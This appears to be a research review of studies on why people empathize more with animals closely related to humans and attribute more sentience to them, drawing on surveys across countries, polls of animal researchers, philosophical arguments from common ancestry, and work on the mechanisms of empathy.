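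The youngest children's average rankings were also closer together, much as the French children's decline was shallower than the adults'. Each young child may have seen less difference between the animals, but disagreement among the children would also bring the averages closer together.

Although the order was similar, the reasons behind it seemed to change with age. An animal's resemblance to humans predicted its rank in every age group, with correlations of about 0.76 in children and 0.94 in adults. Adults tended to judge that animals more like humans were also more able to feel pain (0.69), but children's judgments of the two were almost unrelated (0.03 or less). The youngest children's rankings followed an animal's looks most closely (0.80). Children and adults can therefore show much the same decline for different reasons, so its early appearance doesn't prove that a single inborn response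 lasts into adulthood.

### Beliefs about animals in other cultures

None of the studies discussed here gave the photograph test to a non-European sample, so the evidence from other cultures is less direct. The broadest evidence comes from *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (Neldner, Maurits and colleagues, 2026). Interviewers in 33 communities asked 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17, and 190 adults, whether animals have thoughts and feelings. They then asked anyone who said yes whether animals think or feel like humans.

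Most participants said that animals have thoughts and feelings. In the researchers' model, a child of average age, nearly 11, has an 88 per cent chance of saying that animals have thoughts and a 97 per cent chance of saying that they have feelings. The same child has a 78 per cent chance of saying that animals' thoughts are different from ours, but a 65 per cent chance of saying that their feelings are the same. Older children were more likely to say that animals have thoughts and feelings, but views on whether these were humanlike did not change overall with age.

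Neldner and colleagues describe the belief that animals lack humanlike thoughts as potentially universal. But in two communities, one in rural Congo and one in rural Colombia, children of average age were, by the model's estimate, more likely to say that animals think like humans than that they think differently. Rural adults were also less likely than urban adults to see a difference (57 against 80 per cent). The belief is therefore very widespread, but its strength varies. Even the youngest children held it, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be either inborn or learned very early.

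This study does not test the decline, because the interviewers asked about "animals" in general and participants could have been thinking of anything from a dog to an ant. The word may also bring different species to mind in a Zambian village and a German city. The results do suggest that people see human thought as distinct, even though adults' empathy scores showed no jump at humans. People can feel they understand an orangutan as well as a person and still believe that it thinks differently.

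*Experience with animals, religion, and social integration predict anthropomorphism across five countries* (Amici, Gomez-Melara and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to testing the decline, because it compared monkeys with other animals. In the study, 741 adults in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Spain rated how far they agreed that each had emotions, intentions, consciousness and a mind. Monkeys scored only slightly higher. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.87 for emotions against 0.86 for other animals, and 0.76 for consciousness against 0.73.

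Christians and people without a religion attributed significantly more consciousness and mind to monkeys than to other animals, but Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus, and followers of other religions did not. If that pattern is reliable, the first step of the decline in attributed sentience is partly cultural. However, the sample included only 21 Buddhists and Hindus, too few to show that they make no distinction. All 260 Muslims lived in Indonesia or Malaysia, while almost all the people without a religion lived in the other three countries, so it is hard to separate religion from other differences between those places. Amici and colleagues urge extreme caution about such broad religious groups.

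In the same study, people with more "urban" experience of animals, such as keeping pets, visiting zoos and watching animal films, attributed more emotions and other mental states to monkeys and other animals. People who often encountered monkeys where they lived saw them as physically more like humans, better at deceiving others and better able to tell good from evil, but less able to feel pain. Amici and colleagues suggest that conflict may explain this, since monkeys raid crops and people may keep a moral distance from animals they have to drive away. Experience with a close evolutionary relative can make it seem more humanlike while reducing sympathy for it.

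### What a test outside Europe would decide

Perception and learning together fit this evidence better than either alone. Resemblance to humans can explain why children and adults, autistic or not, rank animals so similarly. Practice at reading people can explain why the decline is steeper in most adults, especially among the animals most closely related to us. The belief that one human matters more than a hundred dogs probably owes more to what people learn from their society. The explanation for the shared ranking is the least certain, because European children and adults could all have absorbed the ranking from the same culture.

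Repeating the photograph test would help most where people learn a different ranking of animals. Li Shizhen also ranked animals from insects up to humans, so a similar result in China would not rule out learning. Foraging communities that regard certain animals as persons, or villages where monkeys are pests, would be better choices. If people there still felt they understood monkeys better than birds, and birds better than fish, the decline could not require European lessons about animals. If an animal's local reputation moved it far up or down the order, learning would have to do much more than make the decline steeper.

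Asking people which of two animals they understand better might not work in every culture. Adolescents in one Namibian foraging community, the Hai//om, were unusually likely to tell Neldner and colleagues that animals lack thoughts. The researchers suggest that this may reflect a local norm against claiming to know what others have in mind. People who follow such a norm might find the question odd, so researchers would also need to ask which animal they would save.

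Finding the same decline in every society wouldn't prove that it is inborn, since children everywhere get most of their practice with human faces and voices. Researchers would need to test children from age three or four in each society. An inborn response should already be strong at that age, unless it matures late. Practice with humans should make the decline steeper at similar ages everywhere, whereas the effects of local teaching should depend on what children are taught about animals and when.

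## Which animals are believed to feel, and whether that belief is a bias

People may empathize less with evolutionarily distant animals because they believe those animals feel less. Someone who thinks a scallop feels nothing has little reason to pity it, and if that belief is right, the lack of pity isn't a prejudice. Both specialists and the general public attribute less sentience to animals more distantly related to humans, but scientists and philosophers disagree about whether they should.

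### Public beliefs, from dogs to mealworms

*Attribution of Cognitive States to Animals* (Eddy, Gallup and Povinelli, 1993) was an early study of these beliefs. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal cite it among several studies which found that people attribute more human mental states to animals that look and behave more like us. But mental states include thoughts as well as feelings, and a person who doubts that a sheep makes plans may still believe that it gets frightened.

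Rucinque, Souza and Molento (2017) later asked directly about feeling in *Perception of Fish Sentience, Welfare and Humane Slaughter by Highly Educated Citizens*, a survey of 782 people in Bogotá and in Curitiba, a city in southern Brazil. About three-quarters believed that fish can suffer and have emotions such as fear and joy. Participants also rated the ability of 11 animals to feel emotions on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave lower ratings to animals more distantly related to humans, although the differences among humans, other mammals and birds were not statistically significant. This pattern is therefore not confined to Europe, but 95 per cent of the participants had at least begun higher education, so they had probably learned much the same biology as educated Europeans.

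Tamioso, Rucinque and colleagues (2018), in *Perception of animal sentience by Brazilian and French citizens*, used the same animals and the same scale with 388 people in Curitiba and 350 in Clermont-Ferrand, in central France. The table shows the percentage who gave each animal the top score, meaning it certainly feels emotions. These percentages combine the paper's separate figures for men and women.

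| Animal | Millions of years since its lineage split from ours | Top score, Curitiba | Top score, Clermont-Ferrand | "I do not know", Clermont-Ferrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baby | – | 91% | 91% | 2% |
| Rat | about 90 | 55% | 47% | 6% |
| Dog | about 95 | 89% | 78% | 1% |
| Wolf | about 95 | 75% | 69% | 4% |
| Cattle | about 95 | 70% | 61% | 2% |
| Sheep | about 95 | 69% | 59% | 2% |
| Chicken | about 319 | 53% | 35% | 8% |
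| Pigeon | about 319 | 47% | 31% | 13% |
| Fish | about 432 | 36% | 18% | 21% |
| Butterfly | 615 to 824 | 21% | 11% | 36% |
| Cockroach | 615 to 824 | 20% | 10% | 35% |

The French participants were more sceptical about every animal, but the two cities ranked the animals in the same order. The rat is the clearest exception to the effect of distance, because it scored lowest of the mammals despite being our closest relative in the table apart from the baby. People also became much less sure as distance increased (last column). More than a third of the French participants gave no rating for insects, which is different from saying that insects feel nothing.

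People rank pets in much the same way. Faunalytics' *Not All Companion Animals Are Seen As Equal* describes a survey in which 734 people rated the abilities of pet species. Mammals received the highest ratings, followed by birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and a group of invertebrates that included a tarantula and a stick insect. Ratings for fish and amphibians did not differ significantly on the question about suffering.

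Many people nevertheless believe that insects feel pain. *Submission of Evidence to Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities sent to the British Parliament, cites an American survey in which 65 per cent of people thought that honey bees could feel pain, 56 per cent thought ants could, and 52 per cent thought termites could. In June 2021 the organisation asked 1,963 people in the United Kingdom similar questions and weighted the answers to match the population. For dogs, pigs, cows and chickens, 98 or 99 per cent agreed that the animal can feel pain. The figure was 77 per cent for fish, 73 per cent for honey bees, 54 per cent for flies and 44 per cent for mealworms, which are beetle larvae.

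In the weighted results, lobsters (83 per cent), octopuses (81) and crabs (78) all scored higher than fish, even though they are more distantly related to us. In the unweighted results, lobsters tied with fish at 82 per cent and crabs scored lower at 79, while octopuses scored 89, so only octopuses are a clear exception to the order of evolutionary distance.

For each animal, fewer people agreed that it was "sentient" than agreed that it could feel pain. The gap was largest for lobsters, with 59 per cent agreeing that they were sentient and 83 per cent that they could feel pain. Anything that feels pain is sentient in the usual sense, so many participants probably took the word to mean something more demanding, such as thought or self-awareness. Surveys that use different words for feeling can therefore give quite different impressions of what the public believes.

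### Animal researchers and conservationists

*Animal emotions and consciousness* (Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 100 animal behaviour researchers, most of them in North or Central America. Respondents judged what share of the animals in each group have emotions that shape their behaviour, and rated their confidence in their answers. The table gives the percentage who answered "most" or "all or nearly all", first among all respondents and then among those who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

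| Animal group | All researchers | Confident researchers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human primates | 98% | not given | 4.5 |
| Other mammals | 89% | 96% | 4.2 |
| Birds | 78% | 95% | 3.7 |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | 73% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Fish | 52% | 81% | 2.9 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 85% | 2.8 |
| Insects | 25% | 45% | 2.5 |
| Other invertebrates | 21% | 38% | 2.4 |

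The researchers' beliefs follow animals' relatedness to humans about as closely as the public's do, and octopuses and their relatives are again the main exception. Belief in animal consciousness, which Zipple and colleagues defined as an animal's awareness of its own existence, was somewhat lower but followed a similar pattern.

A group's average confidence score predicted 92 per cent of the variation in how widely researchers attributed emotions to that group. Zipple and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to assume an animal lacks emotions when they are unsure. One participant, who had denied consciousness to every non-human animal, explained, "I'm a scientist, I don't guess." The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it suggests because it comes from only eight group averages. Confidence and attribution also both fall with evolutionary distance, so they would correlate even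 if neither affected the other.

Among only the researchers who were confident in their answers, the figures for fish and reptiles are much closer to those for mammals, which suggests that uncertainty accounts for much of the decline among vertebrates. The figure for insects is still far lower. This is only a partial check, because researchers who find the evidence for an animal's emotions thin are unlikely to feel confident either way, and very few were confident that any group lacked emotions. Leaving out the unsure researchers would therefore raise the figures even if they were right to be unsure.

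In the survey, 81 per cent of researchers said that being closely related to humans was "not at all necessary" for an animal to have emotions, yet 68 per cent said that relatedness had been at least somewhat important in shaping their assessments. For facial expressions the figures were 91 and 51 per cent. Zipple and colleagues consider such pairs of answers logically inconsistent, and therefore signs of bias. But the answers are compatible if researchers use relatedness as evidence. A doctor can give weight to a cough when diagnosing pneumonia without believing that everyone with pneumonia coughs. The survey therefore does not show that researchers are wrong to rely on relatedness.

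Conservationists depart from the order more often. *A Global Survey on the Perception of Conservationists Regarding Animal Consciousness* (Yakhlef, Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2025) asked 87 people who work with wildlife to rate 15 species from 1 (no consciousness) to 7 (consciousness comparable to humans). Chimpanzees scored 6.6, and elephants and dolphins 6.2. The raven came next at 5.7, ahead of the wolf (5.5), leopard (5.2) and rat (4.9), and the octopus tied with the wolf. The honeybee, at 3.3, scored just above the salmon (3.2) and tree frog (3.1), although a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 among 87 people means little.

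Comparisons between equally distant species are more informative. The raven scored 1.6 points higher than the house sparrow, although both are songbirds, and the honeybee scored 1.1 points higher than the housefly. Yakhlef and colleagues suggest that published research and media reputation raise the scores of ravens and octopuses. If so, the conservationists were partly responding to evidence, but only for the species that scientists and film-makers had chosen to study or film.

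People with professional knowledge of animals aren't always more willing to believe that animals have emotions. Among the Curitiba participants who rated butterflies in Tamioso and colleagues' survey, 25 per cent of veterinarians and 27 per cent of biologists said that butterflies have no emotions, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary citizens.

### The argument from common ancestry

Relatedness could be good evidence of feeling for the following reasons:

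1. Humans feel, and their feelings depend on certain structures or processes in the nervous system.
2. Related species inherit much of their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and they usually share more the more recently their lineages split.
3. A closer relative is therefore more likely to have whatever produces feeling in humans.
4. People should accordingly be less confident that distant species feel, unless they have other evidence.

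Biologists have good evidence for the premise about inheritance. Zipple and colleagues note, for example, that some brain regions that start and regulate human emotions, such as the amygdala, seem to share an ancestral origin with regions in other species. But nobody knows which parts of the nervous system produce feeling, and the shape of the decline depends on the answer.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch discusses this problem in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026), he takes seriously the possibility that fish feel, partly because they share certain midbrain mechanisms with other vertebrates. If those mechanisms are enough for feeling, a trout is as likely to feel as a cow. If feeling requires something only mammals have, the probability drops sharply outside the mammals. Neither theory predicts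 that the probability declines gradually with evolutionary distance.

A gradual decline in confidence could still be reasonable for someone who is unsure which theory is right. Suppose a person considers three theories equally likely: one limits feeling to mammals, another to vertebrates, and the third to animals with brains. That person should be certain that cows feel, two-thirds confident that trout do, and one-third confident that bees do. The researchers' falling confidence may partly reflect this uncertainty.

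Birch reasons similarly about insects. Adult insects have a brain region called the central complex, which he argues makes feeling a realistic possibility for them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that several leading theories tie consciousness to connections among parts of the brain, not to a particular region. Birch accepts that this is a judgement call and that another panel of experts could decide differently.

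Another objection is that sentience may have evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had neither a large brain nor camera-like eyes, so the two groups evolved them separately. If feeling also evolved separately in octopuses, the remoteness of that ancestor is little evidence about whether they feel. Common ancestry gives us a reason to think cows feel that we don't have for octopuses, but the absence of that reason isn't evidence that octopuses feel nothing. The argument's conclusion is compatible with this because it allows for other evidence.

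For distant animals, the other evidence is mostly behaviour. Birch particularly emphasises signs that an animal weighs risks against opportunities, as hermit crabs do when they trade off the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to leave. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, presumably without feeling anything. Relatedness helps to interpret such behaviour. When a human and a monkey both pull away from something painful, they probably do so through mechanisms inherited from a common ancestor. A crab's similar behaviour could have a different cause, so it is weaker evidence of a similar feeling.

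A third objection is that people's beliefs don't follow the argument. Lobsters and mealworms are equally distant from us, but they were 39 points apart in the British poll. Some such gaps may be reasonable. Mealworms are larvae, and Birch considers the case for feeling weaker in insect larvae than in adult insects because the larvae's central complex is not fully developed. But caterpillars are larvae too, and the British participants were slightly more likely to attribute pain to them (58 per cent) than to adult flies (54). The argument also can't explain why people in Curitiba and Clermont-Ferrand were less sure about rats than about sheep.

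Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* that such mismatches arise because people rely too much on humanlike abilities such as language, reasoning and self-recognition, and too little on bodily and emotional evidence, so animals without these abilities seem less conscious than the evidence warrants. However, they deliberately avoid saying which animals are conscious, and it is hard to say how large the error is without an agreed standard for how much belief a given body of evidence warrants. They also say that people recognise pigs' feelings much less readily than dogs', but on the simple question of pain, the British poll found almost no gap, with 98.5 per cent agreement for pigs and 99.1 per cent for dogs.

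It therefore seems defensible to be less confident that a bee feels than that a cow does, while the low ratings for rats look more like a bias. It is also hard to defend concluding that an animal doesn't feel because we don't know whether it does, and this step has the largest practical consequences.

### What uncertainty permits

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers released in April 2024, states that there is strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds. It also states that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects, and that ignoring this possibility in decisions that affect an animal is irresponsible.

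These categories roughly follow relatedness to humans, but relatedness can't be their only basis, because the signatories are more confident about birds than about reptiles, and both are equally distant from us. The difference in confidence must come from how much evidence scientists have, or from what it shows.

Birch takes a similar position. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. The candidates include all adult vertebrates, all adult insects, octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and most crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch holds that anyone whose decisions could make a candidate suffer should consider which precautions would be proportionate. He classes spiders, snails and insect larvae as "investigation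 priorities" because the evidence for them falls short. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some of these animals might be just as sentient as the candidates but less studied.

Birch supports caution by comparing two mistakes. People who wrongly deny that a being can feel tend to do it terrible harm, whereas wrongly treating something as sentient often does much less harm. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong question whether this holds in general. If a fishing ban protects fish that turn out to feel nothing, the people who lose their livelihoods have suffered for no benefit. How often each mistake occurs, and how bad it is, depends on the same facts that are uncertain.

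They also note that ordinary calculation justifies many precautions. A 1 per cent chance of a harm of 1,000 units is an expected harm of 10 units, so accepting a loss of 1 unit to avoid it is worthwhile without any special principle. A stricter principle of caution would sometimes recommend accepting a loss of 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a harm of 500, which is an expected harm of only 5. Neither approach supports ignoring insects, because people who reject the stricter principle still have good reason to take small precautions for them.

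### Less likely to feel, feels less, matters less

The argument from common ancestry supports only the claim that distant animals are less likely to feel. It doesn't show that the ones that do feel have weaker feelings than mammals. A bee might have fewer kinds of feeling than a dog but still feel an injury intensely. The argument also doesn't show that the bee's pain matters less than equal pain in a dog, which is a moral claim.

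Surveys often mix these ideas. Rucinque and colleagues used a scale on which 1 meant that the animal does not feel emotions, 5 meant that it certainly does, and the numbers between meant a growing capacity to feel. Someone who gave fish a 3 could have meant that there is a 50 per cent chance that fish feel emotions, or that fish certainly feel limited ones. Yakhlef and colleagues' scale measures how close an animal's consciousness is to a human's, so a respondent who gives a low score doesn't necessarily doubt that the animal is conscious.

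The British poll comes closest to isolating moral importance, because Rethink Priorities asked participants to suppose that each animal could feel pain and then say whether people should take that pain into consideration. For dogs, 96 per cent agreed, compared with 81 per cent for honey bees and only 42 per cent for flies. Evolutionary distance cannot explain the gap between bees and flies, because both are insects. Doubt about whether flies feel cannot explain it either, because participants were answering on the assumption that they do. Participants might have imagined weaker pain in flies, but many were probably judging that a fly's pain matters less.

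Keeping the ideas apart also matters when there are many animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at roughly 10¹⁹. They consider what would follow if insects were 10 per cent likely to have one-millionth of a human's sentience. Multiplying the three figures gives

10¹⁹ × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 10¹²

This is equivalent to a trillion humans, more than a hundred times the human population. On these assumptions, insects are unlikely to feel anything and would feel very little if they did, but their interests still outweigh ours in total. People can avoid that conclusion by denying that welfare adds up across individuals in this way, or by holding that human lives have extra weight. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, and the other would rather revise the moral principles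 that imply this.

### From belief to behaviour

People who believe that animals have rich emotional lives also report treating them somewhat differently. Kisley (2026) tested this in two samples of American adults (*Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors*). The 343 people in the first sample answered questions about animals' emotions and said which of six things they generally avoided: killing pests such as mice, animal competitions, clothing made from animals, zoos and similar places, feather bedding, and products tested on animals.

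Age, sex and education together explained about 6 per cent of the differences in how many of the six things people avoided, and adding beliefs about animal emotions raised this to about 20 per cent. Most people in the first sample ate every kind of animal food on Kisley's list, so Kisley recruited a second sample of 251 people who had previously described themselves as vegetarian or vegan. Among them, adding beliefs raised the share explained from 14 to 32 per cent for the six things, and from 10 to 27 per cent for the number of animal foods avoided. Even in this sample, 31 per cent reported avoiding none of the foods.

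One group of questions, particularly relevant to evolutionary distance, included the statement "The more similar an animal is to humans, the more rich its emotional life". Average answers in both samples were on the agreeing side of neutral. In the first sample, people who rejected this link avoided more uses of animals, even after Kisley accounted for their other beliefs. This relationship disappeared in the second sample. Kisley suggests that people already inclined to avoid animal products may care less whether an animal resembles us.

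These correlations can't show that beliefs change behaviour. Kisley points out that the influence could run the other way, since eating meat can motivate people to deny that animals have minds, or that it could run both ways. Kisley also did not control for politics, religion, income or experience with animals, which might affect both beliefs and behaviour. All the behaviour was self-reported, and some of it probably had other motives. In the first sample, twice as many people avoided pork as beef, which may have more to do with religion than with beliefs about pigs.

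Some of the questions about beliefs also come close to asking whether people care about animals. One group of questions included the statement that animals' emotional states "matter less than human emotions". People who disagree with it are partly expressing concern for animals, so they would be expected to report avoiding products that harm them. Belief is better tested by questions about how complex and genuine animals' emotions are, and the answers to those did predict avoidance in both samples. But Kisley asked about animals in general, so the results don't show whether someone who attributes less feeling to fish than to pigs also does less to protect fish.

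Believing that an animal feels pain is not enough to make most people avoid eating it. Before weighting, almost 98 per cent of participants in the British poll agreed that chickens can feel pain, and 68 per cent had been eating chicken at least once a week, so at least 65 per cent must have been in both groups.

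## Why closer relatives draw more empathy

People can't perceive divergence time, so the decline in empathy must come from something that changes along with it. This could be the visible features an animal shares with humans, how easily viewers can echo its state in their own bodies, what people believe about its mind, or how familiar it is.

### Why kin selection can't explain it

Biologists have a well-established theory of why animals help their relatives, and it is tempting to extend it to other species. According to the theory of kin selection, a gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread because the relatives may carry copies of it. The biologist William Hamilton stated the condition in 1964:

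*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is what the helper loses in reproduction, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Since *r* is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, a gene for helping first cousins spreads only if the cousin gains more than eight times what the helper loses.

Relatedness in this formula measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the helper's version of a gene. This differs from the share of DNA that two individuals have in common, which is high even between a human and a chimpanzee. Even between two unrelated humans, relatedness is about zero. Chimpanzees, squirrels and beetles leave no descendants in the human population, so saving one can't make any version of a human gene more common relative to the other versions. Kin selection therefore doesn't explain why people would care more about chimpanzees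 than about beetles.

It may still have contributed indirectly, by favouring parents who respond to the faces and cries of their own young. Other animals with similar features might set off the same response. Miralles and colleagues compare human sympathy for animals to adoptions between species, such as a marmoset that wild capuchin monkeys adopted and a gull chick that Caspian terns raised until it could fly. Most such adoptions involve fairly close relatives, but cuckoos have come to depend on other species to raise their chicks. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* (Prato-Previde, Basso Ricci and Colombo, 2022) also discusses the idea that empathy for animals is a side effect of empathy for humans.

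Even if empathy toward animals began as a side effect, it may still have been useful. Miralles and colleagues speculate that it helped early humans predict how wild mammals would react, which would have made hunting easier and dangerous animals less of a threat. But that benefit would have depended on which animals people hunted or feared, and these were not always their closest relatives.

### Humanlike cues

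Miralles and colleagues attribute their results to the features that species share with humans. The human lineage evolved a head, then jaws, then four limbs, then grasping hands, so a species whose lineage split from ours recently has usually inherited more of these features than one whose lineage split off early.

An orangutan's eyes, mouth and hands are arranged much like a person's. On this hypothesis, people who see a photograph of an orangutan therefore interpret it partly with the mental processes they use to understand one another. This makes them feel that they understand the orangutan, whether or not they do. That feeling encourages concern, as empathy does between people, but knowledge and moral views also affect whom people want to help. For instance, people may have been reluctant to save the tick because they know it is a parasite.

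A head makes empathy easier because it brings the eyes and mouth together and gives the viewer somewhere to look. It also shows which way an animal is facing, so the viewer can tell approach from retreat. Viewers hardly begin to feel that they understand jellyfish, mushrooms and rosebushes, which have no head or front end. Most such organisms also don't move around, so viewers have little behaviour to interpret.

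Scallops provide some of the best evidence for this hypothesis. Their empathy scores were as low as those of jellyfish, even though they are exactly as distantly related to us as spiders and cuttlefish are. However, people may also believe that scallops have less of a mind than cuttlefish, so the comparison doesn't prove that visible features are responsible.

Miralles and colleagues interpret the low, flat part of the curve as a minimal response to anything people recognise as alive. The choice task can't show this, because people would have chosen jellyfish and plants in some pairings even if they felt nothing for them.

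The shallower decline among autistic adults supports the idea that people use the same abilities to read humans and similar animals. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond argue that the more human an animal looks, the more people process it as they would a human, so difficulty reading humans should carry over to humanlike animals. But autistic participants still gave the great apes some of their highest scores, so little of any difficulty with humans seems to carry over to apes.

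### Echoing another's state

In 2002, the psychologist Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal proposed a different mechanism, the perception-action model. As Vanutelli and Balconi (2015) explain in *Empathy and Prosocial Behaviours*, seeing another individual in some state automatically activates the observer's own representation of that state. Someone who sees a door close on a friend's finger uses the same representation as when their own finger is caught, and may wince before thinking. This activation happens more easily when the two individuals are similar or socially close.

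Similar bodies matter in this model too, but the animal must also be in a state the observer can echo, such as distress. A viewer can match a dog's injured leg to their own leg, but a snail's cracked shell has no human counterpart. A calm animal with a very human face should produce a weaker echo than an injured one. The model therefore applies most directly to films and pictures of animals in distress.

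Heyes argues in *Empathy is not in our genes* that people learn to match others' states rather than being born with the ability. If so, they should be best at matching the states of the kinds of bodies they have had most practice with, and some of the apparent effect of similarity would come from experience.

Yawning can spread between distantly related species. Vanutelli and Balconi report a study in which 72 per cent of dogs yawned after watching a human yawn. In another study, a human's yawns set off yawning in 48 per cent of juvenile chimpanzees and in none of the infants. Chimpanzees are much more closely related to us than dogs are, so contagious yawning doesn't seem to depend on close kinship, though the two studies may not be strictly comparable and yawning isn't an emotion. Social closeness does seem to matter. Dogs yawn more in response to people they know, and humans catch yawns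 most readily from family, then from friends, acquaintances and strangers.

### When ratings and bodily responses disagree

If people echo an animal's distress, their bodies should show a measurable response. Vanutelli and Balconi report that in Westbury and Neumann's film experiment, empathy ratings and skin conductance rose steadily from birds to four-legged mammals, other primates and then humans. People who scored high on an empathy questionnaire also gave higher ratings and tensed the muscle used for frowning more strongly.

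These results fit the perception-action model, but they don't rule out the other explanations. The psychologist Plous had earlier found that people judged animals more capable of feeling pain if they saw them as similar to humans, and that pictures of those animals in pain produced larger skin conductance responses. The participants could have been reacting to the animals' bodies or to how much pain they believed the animals felt.

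In the follow-up with photographs, *Empathy-Related Ratings to Still Images of Human and Nonhuman Animal Groups*, 86 participants with an average age of 23 reported more empathy for animals more closely related to humans. But their ratings of how interesting, arousing and pleasant they found the pictures also varied with relatedness, which makes the interpretation harder. Close relatives may hold people's attention better, and a stronger reaction of any kind could raise both the empathy ratings and skin conductance.

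Prguda and Neumann (2014) showed participants pictures of adult and infant humans, other primates, four-legged mammals and wild birds in similarly bad situations. According to Vanutelli and Balconi, participants reported the most empathy and arousal for human infants, but no similar increase for infants of other species. The physiological measures did not differ between species. Heart rate was lower when participants looked at infants than at adults, which Vanutelli and Balconi associate with closer attention.

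This is the clearest disagreement between what people said and how their bodies responded, but the result is uncertain. In *Mirroring the emotions of others by autonomic system*, Vanutelli, Venturella and colleagues (2017) describe the same experiment as finding stronger bodily responses to scenes with humans. Vanutelli and Balconi worked on both papers, yet at least one of the two summaries must be wrong or badly incomplete. The earlier one is somewhat more believable because it gives more detail, including how heart rate changed over time.

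Vanutelli and colleagues' experiment also found no general difference between species. They showed 30 children, aged 3 to 11, pictures of children interacting with one another or with cats and dogs. Skin conductance showed no significant effects. Heart rate was higher for unpleasant scenes between children than for neutral ones (84.9 against 82.2 beats per minute), but only girls showed this effect, and there was no such difference for scenes with animals. The experiment was small, and every picture with an animal also included a child, so it was not a good test of whether children respond less to animals.

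The disagreement could arise because people report what they think they ought to feel, or because bodily measures are too noisy to detect modest differences. Still, there is evidence that bodily measures reflect more than arousal. In *Skin Conductance Response to the Pain of Others Predicts Later Costly Helping*, participants watched another person receive painful stimulation and could later spare that person by enduring pain themselves. Those with stronger skin conductance responses helped more. Similar experiments with animals could show whether bodily responses or ratings better predict which animals people will help.

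### Belief in a mind

People might also empathize more with close relatives because they believe those animals have richer minds. Vanutelli and Balconi describe a study in which farmers, city dwellers and animal rights activists thought mammals had more of a mind than cold-blooded animals and invertebrates. Harrison and Hall (2010), in *Anthropomorphism, empathy, and perceived communicative ability vary with phylogenetic relatedness to humans*, found that all three change with relatedness. Their finding fits every explanation discussed here, since someone who sees more human features in an animal may well expect it to think more and communicate better.

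Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, offer a more general theory of when people anthropomorphise, meaning when they attribute human characteristics to something that isn't human. They identify three influences:

1. People use what they know about humans when that knowledge comes easily to mind and seems to apply.
2. People want to explain and predict what other beings do.
3. People want social contact, and look for it elsewhere when they lack connection to other humans.

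Only the first factor gives a straightforward reason for empathy to decline with evolutionary distance, because knowledge about humans seems to apply better to a monkey than to a worm. The other two depend largely on the observer and the situation. A lonely person might see more of a mind in a goldfish than a sociable person does, although the fish is equally distant from both. The theory can therefore help explain why people disagree about the same animal, which divergence time can't.

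The effect of beliefs about an animal's mind can also be tested within one species. Butterfield, Hill and Lord (2012), in *Mangy mutt or furry friend*, did this with dogs and concluded that anthropomorphism promotes animal welfare. Since all the animals were dogs, evolutionary distance can't explain the effect. But the study doesn't show how much of the difference in empathy for dogs and for fish comes from beliefs about their minds.

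### Familiarity and culture

The fourth explanation is that people empathize more easily with mammals because they have seen more of them, in homes, fields, picture books and films. Familiarity can affect empathy even among humans, where evolutionary distance is zero. Cao, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues found that recent immigrants' brains responded differently to the pain of people of their own race and of another race. This bias was weaker in immigrants who had more everyday contact with people of the other race. The effect depended on the overall amount of contact and didn't require close friendships.

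By analogy, seeing many lizards might make lizards easier to empathize with, but there is little direct evidence for this. In the follow-up with photographs, people who were more involved with animals scored higher on general empathy. This may be because empathetic people chose to spend more time with animals, and the result doesn't show whether someone who keeps snakes feels more for snakes in particular. Ragusa writes that children who grow up with reptiles or in places friendly to insects often show a weaker decline. However, the three studies cited for this are about infants' attention to faces, attention to moving bodies, and reactions to spiders and snakes, not the effect of growing up with reptiles.

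Culture can also change empathy, since people who learn that an animal is sacred, dirty or dangerous may respond differently to the same photograph. But this explanation predicts that empathy declines with evolutionary distance only where a culture favours humans' close relatives, and it doesn't explain why so many cultures do. Humanlike cues could be the reason, if storytellers choose bears and rabbits because their faces are easy to read.

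### Ragusa's account and the brain-imaging evidence

Ragusa's 2025 review combines these explanations using predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. The brain's models of other beings developed mainly for humans. A monkey's face and movements fit these models fairly well, while a spider's legs and a snake's way of moving do not. Ragusa proposes that the resulting prediction errors make it harder to work out what the animal feels, which weakens people's impression that it has a mind and their concern for it.

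But surprising behaviour can have the opposite effect. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) found that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism, which is what we would expect if people anthropomorphize to explain behaviour. Both effects are possible if an unfamiliar body makes feelings hard to read while unexpected behaviour makes people look for a mind behind it. Ragusa's theory would then need to distinguish between kinds of prediction error, because prediction error doesn't always reduce the impression of a mind.

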